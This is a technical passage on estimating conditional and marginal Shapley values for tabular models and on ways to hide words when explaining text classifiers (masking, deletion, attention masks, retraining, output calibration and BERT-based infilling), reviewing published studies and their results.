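If g is flexible enough and every coalition has some chance of appearing, the minimum is at g = v for every coalition. The choice of what to hide must not depend on the row's values. For example, if income were hidden more often for rich people during training, a hidden income would suggest wealth, and g would learn a different average.

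Regression never runs the original model on an artificial input. However, a single surrogate has to learn many different prediction problems, and training it on every row under every coalition soon becomes impractical. With 14 features and 30,000 rows, that would require 491 million training examples.

### Which estimator is most accurate

Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) compared all these approaches in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*. Their main simulations drew eight features from a joint normal distribution, with correlations of up to 0.9 between neighbouring features. They used 1,000 rows for training and explained 250 predictions. Because they knew the distribution, they could compute the correct conditional values and measure each method's error.

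The Gaussian and copula methods were the most accurate in most settings, as expected with normally distributed data. When the features followed the skewed Burr distribution, a method that assumed that distribution was the most accurate, the autoencoder came second and the Gaussian method did worse. Parametric methods are therefore the best choice when the distribution is roughly known. Otherwise, Olsen and colleagues found generative methods the next best option at low or moderate correlations. Separate regressions improved as the correlations rose, because the known features then predicted the output better. Surrogates were usually less accurate than separate regressions.

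The methods ranked quite differently by speed. In one simulation, the Gaussian method took about 37 minutes of processor time to explain the 250 predictions. Projection pursuit, a separate regression method, took half a second after training. The Gaussian method spent nearly all of its time running the original model, so it would be much faster for a model that runs quickly. Regression methods spend most of their time on training, which suits a bank that explains thousands of decisions made by the same model but is wasteful for explaining just a few. Training can also become very slow. Tuning a random forest for every coalition of eight features meant fitting 12,192 forests.

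Olsen and Christensen (2026) try to avoid that training in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*. They use TabPFN, a neural network already trained on more than 100 million artificial datasets. TabPFN takes a table of examples and some new rows, and predicts the outcomes for the new rows in one pass, without further training. For each coalition, they give it only the known columns, with the original model's outputs as the outcomes to predict.

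Among the regression methods in their simulation, TabPFN did best, though methods that assumed normal data did better still. On real data nobody knows the correct Shapley values, so they scored each method by the average squared difference between its v(S) and f(x), as Frye and colleagues had done. As derived above, this score is the error in v(S) plus the variance that remains when some features are unknown. That variance is the same for every method, so a lower score is better, but even a perfect method wouldn't score zero.

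| Dataset (features) | Marginal fill-in | Best earlier conditional method | Best TabPFN version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, continuous (7) | 8.679 | 1.169 | 1.135 |
| Abalone, all (8) | 9.144 | 1.180 | 1.142 |
| Diabetes (10) | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.125 |
| Wine (11) | 0.145 | 0.071 | 0.129 |
| Census income (14) | 0.041 | 0.026 | 0.029 |

The marginal column shows how much dependence matters in each dataset, not how good marginal values are.

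Olsen and Christensen say that where TabPFN doesn't win, it is only marginally worse than the best method. That is reasonable for the census data, where TabPFN took three days instead of 35, but not for the wine data, where it closed only about a fifth of the gap between ignoring dependence and using the best method. The wine model was a random forest, whose output changes in sudden steps, and separate random forests predicted that output far better than TabPFN did. This is consistent with Olsen and colleagues' advice to choose a regression method that resembles the model being explained.

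On the larger abalone dataset, TabPFN reduced the time from about 12 hours to 4 minutes, although it ran on a GPU and the earlier method ran on a CPU. TabPFN did poorly as a single surrogate for all coalitions, with the unknown columns marked as missing. Olsen and Christensen suspect that its training data contained few tables with entire columns missing. Adding examples with hidden columns helped considerably, but using TabPFN separately for each coalition was still better overall.

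These tests covered at most 14 features and used every coalition. With hundreds of features, analysts would also have to sample coalitions, which would add sampling error to the error from conditional estimation.

### How estimation errors become false credit

Suppose the estimate of v(S) is wrong by e(S). Shapley's formula is additive, so each feature's credit is wrong by its Shapley value in the game e. The values for the empty and full coalitions are usually accurate, so the errors in the credits sum to zero, and checking that the credits add up to the right total can't reveal them.

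In the two-feature model, if the analyst estimates the correlation as 0.6 instead of 0.8, the value of knowing x₁ = 1 falls from 1.6 to 1.2. At the input (1, 1), the credits change from (0.8, 1.2) to (0.6, 1.4).

Now suppose the features are independent, but a sample of 25 rows shows a correlation of 0.2, as can easily happen with so few rows. The estimated value of knowing x₁ is 0.4, so x₁ gets a credit of 0.2. The correct credit is zero under both the marginal and the conditional definition, because the model doesn't use x₁ and x₁ carries no information about x₂. Marginal estimates can't make this error, because they give an ignored feature zero credit whatever the sample. A supporter of conditional values can defend crediting an unused feature that is informative, but not this credit, which comes only from sampling error. A reader can't tell the two cases apart from the number alone.

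Too much smoothing causes the opposite error. With a bandwidth of 0.5, the empirical method gave 1.28 instead of 1.6, which reduces x₁'s credit from 0.8 to 0.64. A generative method can also produce combinations of features that don't occur, and then the model is again run on unrealistic inputs.

Confidence intervals would help readers judge such credits. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* constructs them for a feature's importance to the whole model, but not for its credit in a single prediction. It defines a coalition's value as −E[(f(X) − v(S))²], so the Shapley values divide the variance of the model's output among the features.

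Squaring the error introduces a bias. If v̂ is an average of B random draws, the expected value of (f − v̂)² is too large by the conditional variance of the output divided by B. The paper divides the draws into two independent batches with averages v̂_a and v̂_b, and uses (f − v̂_a)(f − v̂_b) instead. Because the two random errors are independent, they cancel on average, which removes the bias. The method also uses one part of the data to estimate the dependence between features and another to estimate the importance scores, rotating the parts so that every row contributes to the scores.

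With 500 rows and independent features, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in 91% to 96% of 100 simulations. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, coverage fell to 73% for one and 68% for the other. More data did not fix this, because the standard errors remained too small. This limitation is awkward because strongly dependent features are the main reason to prefer conditional values. The paper recommends treating such features as a group or estimating the standard error by bootstrap.

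In another simulation, the estimator assumed the wrong kind of dependence. It used a Gaussian copula, but the first two features were most closely related at low values. It underestimated the importance of one of these features by 0.109 and overestimated that of the other by 0.094, while the errors for the three independent features were all below 0.03. The intervals for the two dependent features contained the true value in only 80% and 88% of simulations. The paper also proves that the bias is at most proportional to the square root of a measure of distance between the true and assumed dependence, but an analyst with real data doesn't know that distance.

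### Exact values for trees, and the limits of exact computation

Decision trees let us compute marginal values without listing the coalitions. Take a single background row as the baseline, and change its features one at a time to the input's values. The combined input reaches a particular leaf only if one set of a features has changed and another set of b features has not. A feature in the first set completes these conditions if it changes after the other a − 1 and before all b, which happens in a share (a − 1)! b! / (a + b)! of all orders. A feature in the second set breaks them in a share a! (b − 1)! / (a + b)! of orders. To get a feature's exact baseline value, multiply its share for each leaf by the leaf's output, then add the results where the feature completes the conditions and subtract them where it breaks them. Averaging the baseline values over background rows gives the marginal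 values, which TreeSHAP computes in its interventional mode.

TreeSHAP's other mode, called path-dependent, needs no background rows. It follows the input down the tree. Where a split uses an absent feature, it takes both branches and weights them by the number of training rows that went each way. The aim is to estimate conditional values, but Jullum and colleagues warn that the results are often severely biased.

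The earlier hospital example shows why. A tenth of the women in it are pregnant, and the model outputs 0.5 for them and 0.1 for all other patients. Suppose a tree tests sex first and then, for women only, pregnancy. If we know only that the patient is a woman, the method follows the branch for women and gives pregnancy a weight of 10%, which produces 0.14, the correct conditional value. If we know only that the patient is pregnant, the method weights the two sexes equally, although every pregnant patient is a woman, and produces 0.3 instead of the correct 0.5.

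A different tree could test pregnancy alone. It makes the same predictions for all real patients, but its path-dependent credits are different:

| Credits for (sex, pregnancy) | Tree that tests sex first | Tree that tests only pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent | (0.11, 0.27) | (0, 0.38) |
| Marginal | (0.10, 0.28) | (0, 0.38) |
| Conditional | (0.01, 0.37) | (0.01, 0.37) |

The path-dependent method accounts for dependence between features only when a known feature comes above the absent one in the tree. For the tree that tests sex first, the path-dependent credits are slightly further from the conditional credits than the marginal credits are.

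Probably no fast algorithm can compute the conditional credits exactly for every tree. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) classifies which versions of Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Many of the others are NP-hard, and most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method exists for such problems.

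| Model | Baseline and marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, sums of trees | polynomial time | polynomial time if features are independent; NP-hard for the distribution given by a data table |
| Trees that decide a class by majority vote | hard | hard |
| Neural networks of the kinds studied | hard | hard |

The first row may be surprising, because v(S) is easy to compute for any one coalition by averaging over the matching data rows. Informally, a marginal value is an average over a fixed set of data rows, so an algorithm can handle each row and leaf separately and add the results. Computing a conditional value requires dividing by the number of matching rows, which depends on the whole coalition, so the problem doesn't split into independent pieces.

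Even baseline values are hard to compute for voting trees. The proof starts with a logical formula made of m clauses and builds one tree for each clause. Each of these trees votes 1 if its clause is true and an extra feature equals 1. Another m − 1 trees always vote 0, so a majority for 1 requires all m clause trees. With an input of all ones and a baseline of all zeros, the coalitions cover every true/false assignment of the formula's variables. The extra feature has a positive Shapley value exactly when some assignment makes the whole formula true, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. Explaining the average vote instead of the winning class avoids this difficulty, because the ensemble is then a sum of trees.

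These results concern exact answers in the worst case, so they don't rule out useful estimates from sampling. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) looks for more cases where exact computation is feasible, among models made of linked multidimensional arrays.

Marzouk and colleagues also study models that read sequences of symbols. Weighted automata process a sequence by multiplying one matrix per symbol. Their marginal values can be computed in polynomial time even when the symbols depend on each other through a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes from step to step and determines which symbols are likely. Conditional values remain hard to compute in that setting. For recurrent neural networks that accept or reject a sequence, marginal values are NP-hard to compute even if the symbols are independent. The proof uses efficiency, which implies that if a network rejects the given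 sequence, the credits sum to minus the share of all sequences of that length that it accepts. Anyone who could compute the credits quickly could therefore tell whether the network accepts at least one sequence of that length, which is an NP-hard question.

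## How a word is made absent, and how models react

The methods described so far were mostly designed for tables, where all rows have the same columns, a column means the same thing in every row, and an analyst can replace one cell with a value from another row. None of this holds for text, so people who explain text classifiers have had to find other ways to make a feature absent.

### Why background rows don't work for text

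Suppose a classifier gives the probability that a film review is positive, and we want to explain its output for "The plot was thin but the cast was great". The features are the nine words, and only "plot", "thin" and "great" are known. The marginal method takes the other six words from a random review. If that review is "I watched this twice with my kids last weekend", the combined text is "I plot this thin with my kids last great".

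As in a table, the absent features keep their relations to one another (here, the phrase "with my kids" stays intact) and lose only their link to the known features. In text, that link includes grammar, so "plot", which was a noun, now reads as a verb, and "great" no longer describes anything. Nearly every draw for nearly every coalition would be a string that no reviewer would write, whereas in the hospital example half the draws for one coalition were impossible patients.

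Texts also differ in length. If the review being explained has nine words, a four-word review such as "Not worth the money" has no words for positions five to nine, and a 200-word review has 191 words too many.

Most models read text that a tokenizer has split into tokens, which can be words or parts of words. If every token is a feature, some coalitions contain only part of a word. Software that treats whole words as features has to handle each word's tokens together. Seldon's explanation library, which masks words for a method called Anchors, replaces a word's first token with a mask token and removes the rest. A three-token word then becomes one token, and everything after it moves two places earlier.

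In *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) keep the random draws but make them less disruptive. Their method, FRED, replaces an absent word with a random word of the same part of speech. It can turn "Poor drinks, decent food, great service" into "Poor seats bad boost great house", which keeps the pattern of adjectives and nouns but makes little sense. If the absent word is positive or negative, FRED also picks a replacement of the opposite sentiment to make the word's effect more visible. This measures the effect of reversing a word rather than removing it. If a model adds 1 for each positive word and subtracts 1 for each negative one, removing "great" lowers the score by 1, but changing it to "awful" lowers the score by 2.

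FRED also has a simpler mode that replaces every absent word with the same predefined token. Lopardo and colleagues took this from the default behavior of the official software for SHAP, Anchors and another popular method, LIME.

Replacing every absent token with the same placeholder gives a baseline value function, v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest), where the reference b is a row of identical placeholders. Most of what people call SHAP for text is therefore a baseline Shapley value rather than a marginal or conditional one. For instance, *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) computes SHAP values by replacing absent tokens with the unknown-word token.

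This is convenient because the analyst needs no background texts. But the credits add up to f(x) − f(b), so they depend on what the model outputs for a row of placeholders. If the classifier gives our review 0.95 and nine mask tokens 0.80, the credits add up to only 0.15. If it gives the mask tokens 0.30, they add up to 0.65.

### Ways to hide a word

Most current text models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding and combines it with information about the token's position. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's numbers using a weighted average over the tokens in the text. An analyst can hide a word at any of these stages.

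Deletion takes the word out of the text. Without "thin", our review becomes "The plot was but the cast was great". Nothing marks the gap, and every later word shifts one place earlier. Deletion can also turn two different coalitions into the same text. The review contains "was" twice, and keeping only the first gives the same text as keeping only the second, so the model must give both coalitions the same output.

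Replacing a word with a placeholder token keeps the other words in their places. The mask token is a natural choice for BERT, a 2018 language model that learned by guessing words hidden behind such tokens. But Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists the mask token as optional, and many models that generate text have none. Other possible placeholders are the unknown token, which normally stands for something the tokenizer can't represent, and the padding token, which extends short texts to a common length. Neither usually appears in the middle of an ordinary sentence.

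Another rule replaces the word's embedding with zeros. The zero vector doesn't inherently mean "absent". It is a point in the embedding space like any other, and usually no real token has that embedding.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, introduced a rule that leaves the text alone and hides words from the attention mechanism. If a_j is the attention that some token pays to token j, the new weight is

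a′_j = a_j m_j / Σ_k a_k m_k

where m_j is 0 for a hidden token and 1 for a visible one. If three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, hiding the second raises the others to about 0.71 and 0.29. As with deletion, the model receives nothing from the hidden word, but the remaining words keep their original positions.

| Removal rule | What the model receives in the gap | Positions of the other words |
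|---|---|---|
| Deletion | nothing | later words move forward |
| Mask, unknown or padding token | a token with its own learned embedding | unchanged |
| Zero embedding | a position with no word content | unchanged |
| Attention mask | nothing | unchanged |

All of these rules disrupt syntax, but in different ways. A mask token after "The plot was" marks where a word is missing, and BERT may infer that the word is probably an adjective, whereas deletion leaves no such marker.

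Software defaults don't always make it obvious how words are hidden. The SHAP library hides them with a text masker, which has no fixed placeholder by default and masks tokens "according to the given tokenizer". If the model generates text and the user supplies only a tokenizer, SHAP inserts an ellipsis and merges neighbouring gaps into one, so the input no longer shows how many words are missing. A comment in the code calls this "text infilling", although SHAP doesn't fill in any words.

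Captum, another explanation library, uses token 0 as its default placeholder and describes 0 as a common number for the unknown token. But in SHAP's *Using custom functions and tokenizers*, an example classifier's code treats token 0 as padding and hides it from attention. For that classifier, Captum's default would act as an attention mask. Someone who reports SHAP values for text should therefore state which placeholder they used and how the model handles it.

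### Which rules models tolerate best

Hase and colleagues compared five removal rules: deletion, the mask token, zero embeddings, the attention mask and infilling, which replaces absent words with words that a language model predicts. They trained BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on two tasks. In SNLI, the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In SST-2, it predicts whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. They trained ten copies of each model for each task, with different random seeds, so that the result wouldn't depend on a single training run.

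Then they hid a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in each test input and measured accuracy. Every rule hides the same share of the text, so a larger drop in accuracy under one rule should be due to the rule, not the loss of information. They therefore took accuracy as a sign of how familiar the altered inputs were to the model.

The attention mask and the mask token did best. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best rule by up to 1.6 points for BERT and 5.5 for RoBERTa. The largest gaps on SST-2 fell between those figures. Zero embeddings were up to 10.5 points behind the mask token for BERT on SST-2, and infilling was regularly more than 10 points behind the best rule.

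The mask token probably works well partly because BERT and RoBERTa processed huge numbers of mask tokens in pretraining, while learning to guess hidden words. Hase and colleagues call an input out-of-distribution if it is unlike the data from the last stage of training, though, and only the earlier stage contained mask tokens. A model pretrained without mask tokens may react quite differently to a placeholder.

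The poor result for infilling is more surprising, since infilled sentences look much more like real ones. One reason is that accuracy isn't a fair measure of infilling, which can add evidence for a different label, while a mask token removes evidence. Suppose the task in an SNLI example is to decide whether "A man is playing guitar" implies "A man is playing an instrument". A language model might reasonably replace "guitar" with "football". The second sentence would no longer follow from the first, so a perfect classifier would change its answer, which the test would count as an error.

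The procedure also favoured the other rules over infilling. For those rules, Hase and colleagues hid ten different random sets of tokens in each input and took the majority prediction. Infilling was over ten times slower, so they used only one set per input. With 80% of the tokens hidden, a given token stays visible in at least one of ten versions with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The ten predictions together therefore used most of the text, while the single infilling prediction used a fifth of it plus the tokens the language model filled in.

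Voting helps even without this wider coverage. If each version gave the right answer to a two-way question 70% of the time, and the errors were independent, a majority of ten would be right about 90% of the time. Errors on versions of the same text aren't independent, so the real benefit was smaller, but it could still explain much of a 10-point gap. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether infilled texts are unfamiliar to the model. The comparison of the other four rules is sounder, because they all had ten votes and none of them introduced new words.

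Accuracy is also a coarse measure for Shapley values, which usually divide up a probability or a similar score. If hiding a neutral word lowers the probability of the right class from 0.95 to 0.55, accuracy doesn't change because the prediction is still correct, but the word gets a large credit whenever this happens.

### Outputs that depend on the random seed

Hase and colleagues are not quite convinced by the common complaint that, when words are removed, the output may change because the input is unfamiliar and not because information is lost. They say that for one trained model the cause is clear, since replacing some features changed the output. The altered input would have been familiar only if the model had been trained on different data, and it would then have been a different model.

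Their own argument assumes that a typical reader expects an explanation to show how the model has learned to interpret words as evidence for or against a decision. What a model learns comes from its data and training algorithm, so a credit that depends heavily on the random seed or on the designer's choice of starting assumptions (the model's prior) reflects something other than what the model learned. They call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term from earlier work by Jacovi and Goldberg.

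They give an example in which every text has one word. Someone trains BERT on a sentiment dictionary and uses the mask token to mark a word as absent. Every word's credit is f(word) − f(mask). The dictionary contains no mask token, so the training data don't determine f(mask), which depends mostly on the model's prior and the training settings.

Suppose two networks trained with different seeds match each other's output on every word in the dictionary, but one outputs 0.5 for the mask token and the other outputs 0.9.

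| Word | Output of both networks | Credit if f(mask) = 0.5 | Credit if f(mask) = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| adequate | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| awful | 0.05 | −0.45 | −0.85 |

Training doesn't determine f(mask), just as it didn't determine the output for a pregnant man in the hospital example. Yet whether "adequate" counts for or against a positive prediction depends on f(mask). In the hospital example, one could defend using impossible inputs on the grounds that sensors fail and clerks make mistakes, but that defence is weaker here because reviewers don't type mask tokens.

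It is less clear how much the seed matters for longer texts. Hase and colleagues leave that question to future work, but Zafar and colleagues have some evidence. They trained two BERT classifiers on IMDB film reviews, changing only the initial random parameters, and replaced absent tokens with the unknown token. The two classifiers never had exactly the same top quarter of tokens by Shapley value. When Zafar and colleagues hid whole sentences instead, the top quarter of sentences was identical for 53% of reviews.

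This is partly because a review has far more tokens than sentences, which makes an exact match among the top tokens much harder to achieve. There was also a lot of sampling error. Across ten explanations of the same review with the same BERT model, the typical overlap between runs was 62 points higher for sentences than for tokens. On a set of Wikipedia articles, though, the tokens agreed better across seeds than the sentences did. So the disagreement is real, but we can't tell how much of it comes from the model's reaction to placeholders.

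### Training on masked text

If a model has never learned what a placeholder means, one remedy is to teach it, which Hase and colleagues call Counterfactual Training. For each text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label in which only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens remain visible. They choose those tokens at random because computing real explanations during training would take too long.

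They tested this with BERT on SNLI, using every removal rule except infilling, which was too slow. Accuracy on partly hidden inputs rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the rules almost vanished. The choice of rule had mattered mainly because the models hadn't been trained to handle any of the rules. On complete texts from six datasets, the training lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average. The largest loss was about 1.5 points, on a set of medical research questions, and accuracy on one dataset rose very slightly.

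Hase and colleagues then searched for the small sets of words that best preserved a model's confidence in its prediction. These sets left the ordinary SNLI models slightly more confident than the complete text did. For models trained on masked text, even the best sets lowered confidence by about 14 points on average. This suggests that the ordinary models' confidence on those fragments was largely a reaction to strange inputs. Standard scores for explanations are higher when a model is confident on a fragment, so a model can look easier to explain because it behaves erratically on incomplete text.

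Training on masked text also changes what the Shapley values mean. A model trained to predict labels from partly hidden texts ideally learns the probability of each label given the visible words, for the same reason that a surrogate learns the conditional value function. The calculation still uses a fixed placeholder, but the model now treats it as "unknown", so v(S) moves towards a conditional value.

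The objections to conditional values then apply too. Suppose that reviews mentioning a certain director are mostly positive, but a classifier trained on complete reviews relies on their adjectives and ignores the name. In some masked copies, the name is the only useful word left, so retraining on these copies encourages the model to use it. The name can then receive credit even though the original model ignored it. This doesn't violate the dummy property, because the retrained model does respond to the name.

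So the explanations describe the retrained model. This causes no difficulty in the situation Hase and colleagues have in mind, because the developer deploys that model and the explanations describe its actual predictions. They criticise an earlier proposal, EVAL-X, for training a separate model only to evaluate explanations, but an auditor who retrains a copy of a company's classifier does much the same. Even if the copy is about as accurate as the original, it may rely on different words, just as the functions f = x₁ and g = x₂ use different features but give the same outputs when the two features always agree.

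Training also covered only complete texts and texts with at most half their tokens visible. Shapley's formula gives every coalition size the same total weight, so about half the weight falls on coalitions in the gap between them. The model probably handles these coalitions well, since it was trained on both sides of the gap, but adding some lightly masked copies to the training data would be an easy precaution.

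More recent work supports the idea that a model can learn from masked text with little loss of performance, at least if the masking is light. In *Token Masking Improves Transformer-Based Text Classification*, Xu, Bowen and Taheri (2025) randomly replaced tokens with a mask token during training to prevent overfitting, not to improve explanations. They tested three models on three tasks using texts that mix two languages: identifying the language of each word in Spanish–English text, doing the same for unseen Nepali–English text, and judging sentiment. Masking 10% of the tokens raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for every model on every task. Some gains were tiny, such as from 0.8186 to 0.8188, but one sentiment score rose from 0.492 to 0.540.

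Masking half the tokens lowered the score in six of the nine combinations. This matters because computing Shapley values requires a model that can handle texts with most of their words hidden. Hase and colleagues masked far more heavily and lost little accuracy, perhaps because they kept the complete text in each batch alongside its masked copy. Xu and colleagues trained only on the masked copy.

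### Correcting the outputs instead of the model

Retraining is expensive, and impossible for someone who can't change the model. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and corrects its outputs on incomplete inputs to remove missingness bias, a systematic shift towards certain classes when features are hidden. For example, a brain-scan classifier may begin to predict "healthy" when black squares cover parts of the image, even though the tumour is still visible.

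They measure the bias by how far the mix of predicted classes changes. If the model predicts class y for a share p(y) of complete inputs and a share p′(y) of inputs with hidden features, the bias is

Σ over y of p′(y) · log[ p′(y) / p(y) ]

The bias is zero if hiding words doesn't change how often the model chooses each answer. Suppose a model chooses each of four answers equally often, but when words are hidden it chooses one of them half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time. The bias is then 0.14, using natural logarithms.

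Bias changes each word's credit by that word's Shapley value in the game formed by the errors, as with errors in conditional estimation. If the error depends only on how many words are hidden, every word plays the same role in that game, so every credit changes by the same amount. For example, if a row of 20 mask tokens gives 0.9 instead of a neutral 0.5, each word's credit is 0.02 too low. The ranking stays the same, but neutral words look slightly negative. The ranking can change only if the error also depends on which words are hidden.

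The correction, called MCal, works on the model's logits, the raw class scores that it converts into probabilities. If z is the list of logits for an incomplete input, MCal replaces it with Wz + b. The matrix W can rescale and mix the scores, and the vector b can raise or lower each class's score. With four possible answers, W and b contain only 20 numbers. Sridhar and colleagues choose them so that the corrected output for an incomplete input best predicts the class that the original model chose for the complete input. This fitting problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck in a false optimum. They recommend a separate W and b for each share of hidden features, such as 10% or 20%.

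For text, they used Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of multiple-choice medical exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA, and replaced hidden words with the made-up word "UNKWORDS". They averaged the bias over different shares of hidden words:

| Treatment of the hidden words or the model | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up word, no correction | 0.161 | 0.189 |
| Deletion | 0.150 | 0.259 |
| Attention mask | 0.027 | 0.140 |
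| Fine-tuning on texts with hidden words | 0.170 | 0.152 |
| MCal | 0.001 | 0.009 |

The attention mask again did better than deletion, this time in a much newer kind of model than BERT. Fine-tuning helped surprisingly little, given how much it had helped BERT. The comparison wasn't quite even, because MCal had a separate correction for each share of hidden words, while fine-tuning had to use one model for all of them. Sridhar and colleagues report that MCal usually does worse than retraining when it uses a single correction for all shares.

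They conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial feature of the outputs that can be corrected without changing the model's internals. The table alone can't establish this, because a correction that ignored the question and picked answers at random, in the original proportions, would have a bias of zero. The accuracy results on MedQA give the conclusion some support. The corrected model's accuracy was comparable to or better than the uncorrected model's at every share of hidden words, which random answers could not achieve.

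The measure can also penalise correct behaviour. Suppose 60% of reviews are positive and every word is hidden. The best guess for every review is "positive", so the share of positive predictions rises from 60% to 100%, and the bias is 0.51. Comparing average probabilities instead of predicted classes would avoid this, because a model that gave each review a 60% chance of being positive would show no bias.

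The evidence that MCal improves explanations comes from brain scans. For text, Sridhar and colleagues show only selected examples, in which GPT-4o-mini answered MedQA questions and LIME produced the credits. One question asked the model to choose among four drugs. After the correction, "hematuria" (blood in the urine) and "pain" gained importance, while "suprapubic", which only gives the location, lost some. The change makes medical sense, because blood in the urine is a well-known sign of poisoning by one of the drugs. But credits should show which words the model used, and those may not be the words a doctor would use. Sridhar and colleagues say that experts need to check such results and that faithfulness needs further testing.

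MCal leaves the original model unchanged, so an auditor could use the model's uncorrected output for the complete text and correct only the outputs for incomplete texts. The explanation would then start from the prediction the company's classifier made, which retraining a copy can't guarantee. The values for incomplete texts would still come from a correction fitted to predict the model's choice on the complete text. Like training on masked text, this correction moves v(S) towards a conditional value, although its target is the model's own answer rather than the true label.

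The method also needs the model's logits, which some companies don't release, and a short list of possible answers. If the output can be any token in a vocabulary of 100,000, the matrix W has ten billion entries.

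## Replacing absent words with a language model's guesses

Retraining and output corrections leave a gap in the text and try to make the classifier handle it sensibly. Infilling replaces the absent words with a language model's guesses, so the classifier always receives a complete text. If those guesses follow the way people write, the classifier's average output over them is the conditional value function.

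*Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) explains why this might matter. Suppose a sentiment classifier has learned to treat ungrammatical text as negative. It correctly classifies "It's a masterpiece" as positive, but deleting almost any word breaks the grammar and turns the output negative. Many words in a positive review then get large credit, and the words in a negative review get hardly any, whether or not they express an opinion. Replacing "masterpiece" with "classic" or "failure" keeps the grammar intact, so any change in output must come from the change in meaning.

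### Input marginalization

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, worked out this idea for one absent word at a time. Let f be the classifier's probability for the class of interest and i the position of the absent word. The value of knowing all the other words is

v = Σ over w of P(w | the other words) · f(x with w at position i)

The word probabilities come from BERT. Kim and colleagues put a mask token at position i, and BERT returns a probability for each of the 30,522 tokens in its vocabulary. They put each token at position i in turn, run the classifier on the result, and average the outputs with BERT's probabilities as weights. The original word's credit is the fall in log odds:

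log₂[ f(x) / (1 − f(x)) ] − log₂[ v / (1 − v) ]

In one of their examples, a classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers this to 0.890, which gives the comma a credit of 2.5. BERT's guesses for the same position include "a", with a probability of 0.009, and "not", with 0.002. The classifier gives 0.977 with "a" and 0.457 with "not", but "not" is so unlikely there that it hardly affects the average.

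Running the classifier once for each of the 30,522 tokens in the vocabulary, for every word, is slow, and most of those tokens have almost no weight. Kim and colleagues therefore use only tokens with a probability above 10⁻⁵ and rescale their weights to add up to 1. This left 791 tokens per position on average, and the credits had a correlation of 0.9999 with those from the full vocabulary. A cut-off of 10⁻³ left only 33 tokens and gave a correlation of 0.993. Keeping the 100 most likely tokens at every position gave a lower correlation, 0.982, because some positions have only a few plausible words and others have hundreds.

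If two words are absent, at positions i and j, the average needs the probability of each pair of replacements. The chain rule gives it:

P(w_i, w_j | rest) = P(w_j | rest) · P(w_i | rest, w_j)

With both positions masked, BERT gives the probabilities for position j. Each candidate then goes into position j, and BERT runs again to give the probabilities for position i. With 791 candidates for each position, one pair of absent words takes 792 runs of BERT and about 626,000 runs of the classifier. When more words are absent, the only practical approach is to draw samples, filling one position at a time. The order of filling can affect the result, because BERT's training does not guarantee that different orders give the same joint probabilities.

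Kim and colleagues tested the method on several classifiers. For film reviews from SST-2, they replaced up to a fifth of each sentence's tokens, in order of credit, with words drawn from BERT's guesses, and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's output. A lower area means the output fell faster. Across 700 sentences, the area was 0.497 for input marginalization, 0.517 for the unknown token and 0.528 for the padding token.

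They also used the sentiment tags that people gave individual words in SST-2. On average, 72% of the words tagged as positive had one of their sentence's ten highest credits, compared with 64% with the padding token. Words tagged as neutral got an average credit of 0.053, compared with 0.175 with the padding token. This second difference is hard to interpret without knowing whether the method gives smaller credits in general.

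In a review that calls a film a bit disappointing, the word "bit" got a negative credit for the class "negative" because people often write something stronger there, such as "very". An infilling credit always compares a word with its likely alternatives, and a reader who doesn't know this could easily take the minus sign to mean that the word itself is positive.

### Why "marginalization" here means conditional

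In probability theory, marginalizing a variable means summing over all its possible values. Kim and colleagues sum over the possible replacements for the absent word, which explains the method's name. But they weight each replacement by its probability given the other words, so the method is leave-one-out attribution with the conditional distribution.

A marginal version would weight each replacement by how common it is overall, regardless of the surrounding words. Kim and colleagues tried this too, using word counts from the classifier's training data, and found the credits misleading. They judged this by looking at examples and checking whether the credits highlighted words that should matter for sentiment.

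In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) write the same average with the do-operator, which may also cause confusion. They use it to mean removing a word realistically, with a replacement that fits the context, whereas in Janzing and colleagues' derivation it cuts the link between known and absent features and leads to marginal values.

Harbecke and Alt's method, OLM (occlusion and language modeling), uses the same conditional average. It measures the fall in probability rather than in log odds, and draws 100 replacements per word from BERT instead of listing them. Harbecke and Alt compared its credits with those from deletion and from the unknown token, using RoBERTa classifiers for SST-2, MNLI (which is similar to SNLI), and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical).

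| Correlation of OLM credits with credits from | MNLI | SST-2 | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Unknown token | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.21 |

In *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, Harbecke (2021) reports that deletion and the unknown token agreed better with each other than with infilling. The correlations between deletion and the unknown token were 0.73, 0.64 and 0.35. So infilling gives substantially different explanations, but the correlations can't show whether they are better. Harbecke and Alt note that explanation methods have no general evaluation.

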